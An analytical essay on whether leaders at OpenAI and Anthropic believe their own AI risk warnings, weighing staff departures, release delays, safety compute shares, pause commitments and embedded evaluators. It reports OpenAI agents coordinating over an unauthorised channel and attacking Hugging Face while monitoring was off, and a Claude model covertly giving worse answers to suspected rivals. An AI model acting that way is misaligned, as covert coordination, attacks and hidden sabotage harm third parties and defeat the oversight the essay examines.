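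In February 2026, several people left OpenAI and Anthropic within days of each other for quite different reasons, though the press often treated their departures as one story. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions", but he didn't say exactly why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because of its plans for advertising and the risk that ChatGPT would manipulate its users, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

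The next month, Caitlin Kalinowski resigned over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) describes her as a senior member of the robotics team, so she wasn't safety staff. Hitzig and Kalinowski gave up good jobs on principle, but neither case has much to do with whether executives fear extinction. Sharma's case might be relevant, but his letter is too vague to show whether he doubted his leaders' beliefs or only their willingness to act on them.

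Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 bears more directly on the question. He had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, so he was a capability researcher whose skills were in great demand. He left the industry and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

Yet Coxon also told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving, as State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reported. This is some of the best testimony in Anthropic's favour, because he had just given up his career to criticise the company and had little reason to flatter it. Its main weaknesses are that he had joined only that year and may have been thinking of his colleagues in the safety teams rather than of Amodei.

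Some sceptics suspected that the resignation was a publicity stunt before Anthropic's share sale. Coxon denied it, but someone staging a stunt would deny it too. State of AI argues more convincingly that banks preparing a huge share sale don't want the company's own head of alignment science agreeing in public that AI could kill everyone, which is the kind of story companies normally pay to keep out of the news.

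### Dismissals are different

A dismissed employee didn't choose to give anything up, so his departure isn't evidence of his convictions in the way a resignation is. The dismissal might show what managers will tolerate, but only if outsiders can find out why he was fired.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers for sharing confidential information. Any company might do that, even one whose leaders shared the researchers' views on risk. In April 2024, OpenAI had also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of Superalignment, and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked on safety for a time, over alleged leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, and the firings came after the struggle over Altman's job. That background makes a political motive possible, but it doesn't show that the accusation was false.

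In a more sharply disputed case, the Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. If she was fired for objecting, other safety staff would have learned to keep quiet. If OpenAI's account is true, the firing had nothing to do with safety. Either way, her objection was about erotica, so the case is weak evidence about catastrophic risk.

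### Why protests are a biased sample

Reporters rarely write about researchers who are satisfied with their employer, or who accept losing an argument and go back to work. People who read only about resignations will therefore get too negative an impression of how safety staff see their leaders.

The number of public protests also depends on the size of the team. Suppose that each year a tenth of safety staff leave and a tenth of those who leave protest publicly. A company with 200 safety staff would then see about two protests a year, while a company with three would see one about every 33 years. The larger team would look much more troubled, even though its members are no unhappier and the company employs far more people to work on safety. A lab that deliberately recruits people who fear extinction should expect even more protests.

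Resignations from safety teams also have to be compared with ordinary turnover. OpenAI also lost commercial executives in 2026. Calcalist mentions Denise Dresser, who left after eight months of trying to expand sales to companies, and Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer. If people were leaving every part of the company, a few departures from the safety teams would need no special explanation.

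But the bias can also make a company look better than it is. The most worried people are the most likely to leave, so a team can become calmer because its critics have gone. Those who remain may also keep quiet for fear of losing their shares. A year without complaints is therefore weak evidence that safety staff trust their leaders, especially if many of their colleagues left the year before.

Some researchers have more influence if they stay. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) describes a small group of elite researchers, whom companies are desperate to keep, who publicly criticise their employers and push executives towards stronger safety measures. Brockman's decision to abandon some planned political spending was one example of their influence. An executive who gives way to such researchers may only be trying to keep them, so their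 success is better evidence of their bargaining power than of his fears about AI.

Great wealth also makes protest less risky. Achiam, for instance, had sold more than $10 million of OpenAI shares by the time he testified, and still held millions of dollars' worth. Somebody in that position could resign without changing how he lives, while a junior employee with unvested shares would risk much more. The press usually gives more attention to the senior employee.

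### When safety staff changed a release

The clearest evidence of authority is a model released late because somebody found a problem. Kolter's committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Kolter testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for information had held models up on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back.

His account is hard to weigh without knowing which models he meant, how long they were delayed or what the committee was worried about. If executives accepted a costly three-month delay without complaint, they were probably worried too, but agreeing to give the committee two more days to read a report would say very little about their concern. A small number of formal delays isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a leader who shares his safety staff's fears may postpone a release before anyone has to order him to.

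In July 2025, Altman postponed the release of a model that anyone could download because OpenAI needed more time to test "high-risk areas". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) also quotes a research leader at the company as saying "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI couldn't withdraw the model once people had copies. The model came out in August. The delay shows that safety tests could move a launch date, but OpenAI was giving the model away, so waiting a few weeks cost it little in sales.

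The next case involved a commercial product. In August 2026, OpenAI's tests suggested that its upcoming Astra model might be able to break into many well-protected systems by itself. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. By September, OpenAI was sure enough to put Astra in the highest category of cyber risk. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says Astra was the first model to reach that level and needed stronger safeguards before release.

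OpenAI also restricted who could use Astra's most powerful hacking tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that had nothing to do with security. Customers dislike such interruptions, so the testers' findings evidently led to a change that could cost OpenAI money. Glaese, the joint head of research and safety, explained the decision to reporters, which is a point in favour of the merger. However, the restrictions came just after OpenAI's other models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, and even a developer that dismissed extinction as fantasy would have been very careful with a hacking tool that month.

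### When they lost, or didn't see the problem

Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, some of its safety staff felt pressure to hurry through new tests for catastrophic harm to meet the launch date the company's leaders had chosen. The Sun Journal quoted one of them as saying that the leaders planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Nobody is reported to have found a catastrophic danger that the executives then ignored, but the executives seem to have left the testers too little time to find one. Rushing the tests is an easier way to get the same result as ignoring a known danger, and it leaves critics with less evidence to cite.

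Outsiders can also overrule a safety process. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on real users in India through its Bing search engine. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to review models first, but Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation. OpenAI's advice counts slightly in its leaders' favour, but the episode also shows that a board with formal authority can still fail to stop a partner that already has the model.

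The main problem in the Hugging Face attack was that people who could have intervened didn't understand what they were seeing. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's change from a non-profit structure, has reconstructed the events. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since 12 May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a particular test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

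The company's monitoring software hadn't been running on those tests. More safety staff would have helped only if someone had given them the records to read. The authority to stop a test is also of little use to people who don't know the test should be stopped.

OpenAI has since changed the procedure. If its monitoring system finds that a model has probably broken an important security rule, it sends an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This gives the teams more authority, because the burden of proof is now on the people who want to continue. An executive who doubted the warnings would accept this rule reluctantly, since false alarms will sometimes interrupt expensive training. If OpenAI published how many runs the teams had paused and for how long, outsiders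 could judge whether staff use this power.

Unlike a large team that can only advise, Kolter's committee has considerable powers but seems to have few staff. Those powers are fairly hard to remove, because regulators in California and Delaware made his oversight a central condition of letting OpenAI restructure (Fortune, 2025). On safety questions, directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. But the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone worked for them full-time on overseeing the company. Apart from Kolter, everyone on the non-profit's board also sat on the company's board. The committee therefore depends heavily on what OpenAI's managers choose to tell it.

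Safety researchers have sometimes had influence without formal power. Achiam testified that in February 2018, about two months after becoming a full-time employee, he challenged Musk in front of 50 or 60 colleagues. Musk was leaving OpenAI and seemed to want to race to AGI before DeepMind, which Achiam thought reckless. Achiam said Musk called him a jackass, though Musk denied calling anyone that. At the next meeting, Amodei, who still worked at OpenAI, gave Achiam a trophy urging him never to stop being "a jackass for safety".

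Achiam testified for a company in which he owned shares, against a man who had allegedly insulted him. But if the story is accurate, the trophy is useful evidence about Amodei. At a private meeting, years before he had an AI product to sell, he praised a junior colleague for putting safety ahead of speed.

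## Which commitments are harder to fake than headcount?

A company whose leaders doubted the warnings could afford a safety team, count it generously and dismiss it after a share sale. Such a company might find other commitments harder to imitate. Four questions help to pick them out:

- Would the commitment cost an insincere company more than a sincere one?
- Can outsiders verify it?
- Is it hard to reverse?
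- Does it bring the company little private benefit?

The first question matters most. The fourth helps to answer it, because outsiders can often see that a commitment helps sales even when they can't work out its overall cost.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024, argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that outsiders need good reason to think a developer's statements about risk are complete and accurate, and should get early warning if its plans change. He admits that this is hard, since Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests and a car is much simpler to check than a general-purpose AI model. But he is encouraged by nuclear arms control, in which rival governments let each other's inspectors into weapons sites. He suggests neutral auditors, who could confirm a claim without revealing the secrets behind it, and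 rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims.

Brundage wants proof that a developer isn't dangerous, which is different from proof that its leaders believe their warnings. An auditor can check whether a company gave its safety researchers the chips it promised, but not why it did so.

In the table, a "yes" always counts in the commitment's favour. The ratings are rough, and a particular case can merit a better or worse rating than the one in its row.

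| Commitment | Costs a doubter more? | Can outsiders verify it? | Hard to reverse? | Little private benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety headcount | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Job titles | No | Yes | No | No |
| Published safety research | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Reserved computing power | Yes | Only with an audit | No | Partly |
| Withheld models | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
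| Refused contracts | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Promises to pause | Only if it expects to keep them | The wording, yes | No | No |
| Evaluators inside the company | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Support for binding law | Depends on the law | In public, yes; in private, rarely | Yes, once it passes | Depends on the law |

Job titles are the weakest evidence, because a company can give fifty engineers new titles in an afternoon at no expense. Published research is better evidence than headcount, mainly because a company can't take a paper back once rivals have read it. Support for binding law is hard to rate as a single item, because a company can ask for strong rules in an essay and circulate weaker ones in private, as Anthropic did in autumn 2026.

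In October 2026, Amodei replied to Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticised Anthropic's draft bill, by listing nine decisions from the past year that he said had hurt the company commercially and made AI safer. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the list, which includes Anthropic's support for California's safety law, its strict biological safeguards, the late release of Mythos, the clash with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's list of nine counterexamples included deals for $500 billion of computing power, an in-house chip team and a weaker safety policy. Amodei called the chips and computing ordinary business, but conceded that the company could have handled three of the other items better.

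Comparing the two lists doesn't settle much, because a company that makes thousands of decisions a year can probably find nine that cost it money. Mowshowitz agrees that Amodei's nine were expensive, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic little choice. The most expensive item, Anthropic's recent gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, may also be the least relevant, because it is better evidence of the leaders' generosity than of their fear of AI. If the 5% refers to the whole company, the gift was worth about $48 billion at the May 2026 valuation.

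### How much computing power goes to safety?

Reserved computing power is a strong signal only if the company delivers it. OpenAI's Superalignment team never got the 20% share it was promised, and outsiders learned this only because people who knew the team's work talked to a reporter.

Anthropic has since published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI took about 12%.

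Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on computing power that quarter. If half of that went on research and development, safety work's 6 per cent share was about $1.2 billion a year, enough to employ 1,200 people at $1 million each. If only a fifth did, safety's share was $480 million. Either way, Anthropic probably spends more on computing power for safety research than on the researchers.

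The 6% figure covers only one week, and Anthropic chose the week and decided which work counted as safety. But 6% is low enough for critics to quote against the company, so Anthropic can't have tried very hard to inflate it.

According to IT之家, Anthropic also warned that the share doesn't measure its total effort, because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model. That is fair for some of the work, such as interviewing a model about its motives, which takes a copy of the model and few chips. But Superalignment's researchers said that a shortage of chips held back their more ambitious ideas. The excuse should also get weaker each year, because a company that hands safety research to AI agents will need chips for work that people used to do.

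In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, propose a way to make such figures believable. A developer would log every job that runs on its chips, recording who started it, what data it used and how long it ran. People and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Perhaps every two weeks, the company would publish the totals, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects, and an outside auditor would check them.

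In their illustration, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capability research and 4% on other research. Other research is therefore about 6% of all its research, which happens to match Anthropic's figure for safety.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that such a disclosure can be false in two ways. The company may mislabel the work that auditors can see, or it may do other work on chips they can't see. Dean and Larsen worry most about one version of each, partly because both can happen without anyone telling an outright lie:

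- **Mislabelled work:** A team that trains a model not to cheat on programming tests could call this safety research, although it also produces a better programmer. If managers have to keep capability work under a limit, they will find more and more projects that sound like safety.
- **Outside computing power:** A company could rent chips that its log doesn't cover. Lifland adds that it could pay to have another company's model do its research, or let a model that it supposedly runs for customers do research and then bring the results back in-house.

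Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to state plainly that the company is doing neither. They also want it to appear in the company's financial filings, where a false statement could lead to a lawsuit. Chief executives might then check the numbers themselves before signing, which is the effect a tied-hands commitment is supposed to have.

The log would also have gaps because some customers forbid a developer to keep records of their conversations with its models. For that work, it would show that chips were busy but not what they were doing. Physical measurements might eventually help. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether the electric current flowing into a chip can reveal if it is running the work its owner declared.

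Capability work is harder to define than to log. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) note that the only simple definition companies couldn't dodge would count everything they do as capability work. They settle for a narrower definition that errs on the side of counting too much. Dean and Larsen similarly count any project that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer.

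A rule like this would undercount safety research, but it works well for judging whether executives are sincere, because it leaves out work they would fund even if they doubted their own warnings.

The audit would have to be very accurate, though. Dean and Larsen think extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If they mean 6% of all computing power, the error could exceed the 4% that goes to non-capability research in their illustration. Auditors could then confirm that a company had cut capability work from 66% of its computing power to 20%, as the illustration proposes, but not that its safety researchers had received any chips.

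In the illustration, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 19% to 51% when capability work shrinks. A developer with more customers than it can serve might therefore earn more in the short run by slowing down. Its sacrifice would be falling behind rivals, so it would give up much less under a limit that applied to every developer than under one it set only for itself.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) used an economic model to test whether a leader needs to know what safety research will require before reserving a fixed share of chips for it. In the model, a lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, while a regulator limits how much customers lose and how long new capabilities can be delayed. Among the fixed shares that Gan tried, committing to one early had little downside, unless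 the safety work also made models more capable. In one case, moving computing power from customers to safety early cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Those percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but the result is a reason to be suspicious of a leader who says he wants to reserve chips for safety but must wait until he knows more.

### Models that developers held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but didn't release it that year. The company later said it had preferred to use the model for safety research and hadn't wanted to show off frontier abilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, which made OpenAI famous. Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023. It said the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed by then.

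The strength of this signal depends on what Anthropic expected to lose by waiting. The delay was an enormous sacrifice in hindsight, because the first popular chatbot won hundreds of millions of users, but in spring 2022 hardly anyone knew how popular a chatbot would be. Even OpenAI was surprised. Anthropic was also about a year old, with few staff to look after customers, so it might have waited anyway. The delay is still some evidence of sincerity, since a young company that needs investors usually wants to show them what it has built. But it wasn't a lasting policy, and in March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised it as better than its rivals' best models.

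The delay of Mythos is better evidence, because by 2026 everyone knew what a leading model was worth. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic first had models of this class in February but didn't sell them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime, only partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

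*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, cites reports that Anthropic was projecting $10.9 billion of revenue for one quarter. As a rough estimate, if selling Mythos freely would have increased that by a tenth, waiting cost more than $1 billion that quarter, as much as 1,000 safety staff cost in a year. The lost lead is harder to put in dollars. In October, about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos, it said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. Waiting therefore took up half of Anthropic's lead over GLM-5.3 in that one skill.

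Commercial motives could also explain the limited release of Mythos. A customer who used the model to break into a bank could have cost Anthropic far more than a few months' sales. The limited release also brought publicity, and access became something to boast about, with the programme growing to roughly 200 vetted organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic may also have lacked the chips to serve such a large model to everyone.

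These explanations probably account for some of the delay, but publicity explains the first few weeks much better than the last few. A company that only wanted to advertise a dangerous product could have announced it in April and sold it in May. Fear of lawsuits is harder to rule out, because it would have lasted until the safeguards were ready. So the delay is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders took the danger of hacking seriously, but only moderate evidence that they fear extinction.

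On 12 June, three days after Anthropic put a Mythos-class model called Claude Fable 5 on general sale, the American government barred foreigners from using either model. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it suspended both worldwide. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported that the government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June and that Anthropic restored access the next day. The suspension isn't evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, because a company would obey such an order whatever its leaders thought.

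Fable 5 also had a restriction that was easier to explain by commercial motives. If the model judged that somebody was using it to develop a rival's frontier AI, it would give worse answers without telling them. Outsiders could object only because Anthropic had disclosed this in the 319 pages it published about the model. Researchers found the description within hours, and one policy expert called the restriction "secret sabotage". About a day later, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, but kept it. Executives would want to slow rivals down whether they feared the rivals' carelessness or merely wanted to beat them.

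### The dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, negotiations over military use of Claude collapsed because Anthropic would not let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. On the same day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

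Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, sued, and told a court that billions of dollars of revenue were at risk in 2026. In late March, a federal judge blocked the label and both orders, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its speech. A parallel label survived an appeal and still applied in June, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

Anthropic lost more by refusing than it had expected to. Its leaders must have known they could lose the contract, but $200 million was a small sum for a company raising $30 billion that month. They had much less reason to expect a punishment that no American company had publicly received before. Once it came, they knew how much refusing would hurt the company, and they could have reduced the harm by giving way. Their continued refusal is therefore better evidence of conviction than their original refusal.

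The refusal also brought Anthropic good publicity. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the press covered the dispute as a story about trust, which is what Anthropic sells to businesses. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in late May. Most of the increase presumably had nothing to do with the Pentagon, since sales were growing very fast. But if the dispute accounted for just 1% of it, that added nearly $6 billion to the company's value, almost 30 times what the lost contract was worth. Nobody could have counted on this in February. A company that publicly fights its own government could easily frighten investors away, and in October Anthropic was still warning them of lasting harm to its reputation.

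The biggest limitation of this evidence is that the dispute was about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a person can refuse to help with either while thinking that superintelligent AI will never exist. The refusal is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders will make sacrifices for their principles. To conclude that they fear extinction, we'd also have to know that preventing it is one of those principles.

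### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published a *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models became dangerous faster than the company could make them safe. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes a longtime critic who said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Other developers wrote similar policies.

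Anthropic's commitments bound it only loosely. From the beginning, it reserved the right to revise them if other developers didn't match them. In October 2024, it replaced some measurable thresholds with vaguer ones. In response, SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and it lowered the score again to 1.7 a year later.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in the third version of the policy and replaced it with regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and a list of safety goals that it described as ambitious but non-binding. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it no longer made sense to make "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued in the policy that if the most careful developer stopped alone, those with the weakest protections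 would lead AI development.

GovAI, a research centre that studies how to govern AI, largely agreed. It noted that Anthropic hadn't weakened any existing safeguards, and thought an honest statement of a company's limits was better than a promise nobody expects it to keep. It also warned that developers who had copied Anthropic's policy might now back away from their commitments too. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* replies more harshly that Anthropic's defence may be entirely true but only describes the problem. The company could not afford to stop while investors were paying for rapid growth, so when its promise conflicted with that growth, it gave up the promise.

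Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, the same month it first had a Mythos-class model. The promise had attracted recruits and praise for more than two years, while there was little chance of having to keep it, and the company dropped it at about the time its models became dangerous enough for the promise to matter. Executives who doubted their own warnings would have done the same. But Anthropic then held back Mythos for four months with no promise forcing it to, which such executives would have been less inclined to do.

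A sincere leader could also have dropped the promise for the reason Kaplan gave, so the revision isn't strong evidence of disbelief. It is much better evidence that the promise was never a strong signal. A promise is a credible signal only if breaking it hurts whoever made it, and Anthropic's valuation more than doubled in the three months after the revision. When the policy was new, bettors on a prediction market put the chance that Anthropic would ever pause under it at about a third. By June 2026, they put it at about 2%.

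Some checks on Anthropic have become stronger. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, appoints some of the company's directors, and since April 2026 those directors have been a majority of the board. A later version of the policy lets the trust demand outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. But these powers mostly concern existing models, not the decision to train the next one.

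Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He hasn't named a test result or event that would lead him to that conclusion, so an outsider could never show that he had broken his word. The company's calls for others to be ready to slow down commit it to even less. In June, three days after filing confidentially to go public, it published an argument for preserving the option of a pause. Researchers at Fudan University noted that observers had connected its safety advocacy with its share sale because such dates were so close together.

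### Did OpenAI stop training?

In August 2026, OpenAI reportedly paused its largest reinforcement learning run. An actual pause should be far better evidence than a promised one, because the company can't recover the lost time.

OpenAI describes a narrower pause than the reports do. It says it stopped only the work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security rules, and that paused projects could restart once it had moved them to more secure computers. The interruption was real, but it was closer to a security upgrade than to a decision that the research was too dangerous.

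The pause that Altman and Brockman described in their November memo took place in September and covered OpenAI's most capable models in general, so they may have meant a second pause or a later stage of the first. Outsiders can't check the "real competitive cost" they claimed without knowing how long the pause lasted and how OpenAI used its chips during it. The pause may have brought in money if OpenAI switched the chips to serving customers.

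The pause also came just after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reported that Altman called the attack "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally". He may well have meant it, but OpenAI would have tightened security after such an attack whatever he thought about extinction. A pause before anything had gone wrong would have been much stronger evidence that he believes his warnings.

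### Evaluators inside the labs

Most of these commitments share the weakness that outsiders have to take the company's word for the details. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, wrote in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take" the company's progress "on faith".

Outside testers used to get very little access to models. Before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, the British government's AI Safety Institute tested a nearly finished version. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from the time, concluded that the institute probably had only the shallowest kind of access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. Anthropic's own staff had special techniques for getting the model to answer questions it would normally refuse. A tester without them could easily miss an ability that a determined user would later find.

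In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Within hours, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, observed that Altman did not defend the premise when President Trump called it a "sick conspiracy" two days later. By late November, Amodei reported that evaluators had started work at Anthropic.

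Anthropic says these evaluators will verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the share of computing power that goes to safety. They could therefore fill many of the gaps in the table. With enough access, an evaluator could find out:

- whether the safety researchers asked for chips and didn't get them
- whether a model came out late because of a safety test or because the product wasn't ready
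- whether anyone relabelled a capability project before the totals went to the auditors
- how long a pause lasted and what the chips did instead

Evaluators working inside a company might also see what executives wrote to one another when they thought no outsider would read it. These messages are probably the closest anyone will get to direct evidence of belief, although executives who know an evaluator is present may write more carefully.

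Evaluators can't see work that a company does on someone else's chips and doesn't disclose. They can also become friendly with the people they are watching, or start hoping the company will hire them.

A company that volunteers for evaluation also controls it, which is the more basic problem. It chooses the evaluators, decides what they may see and can ask them to leave. It can also limit what they tell the public, as Anthropic did when it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some redactions may have protected real secrets, but readers can't tell which.

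An insincere company still risks more than a sincere one by inviting evaluators in, because it has more to hide. The difference would be larger if the company gave up some control. It could sign a multi-year contract, let someone else choose and pay the evaluators, and allow them to say publicly how much it had redacted and whether they agreed with its reasons. Brundage's rewards for whistleblowers would also help, since an employee may know about a rented data centre that no evaluator has heard of.

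Brundage also noted that proving good intentions beyond doubt may require giving up flexibility, which some developers will find unacceptable. Amodei defended the weaker scaling policy by saying Anthropic needed flexibility. A leader who believes the warnings may still want room to change course in an emergency, but the more room he keeps, the less others can learn from his promises.
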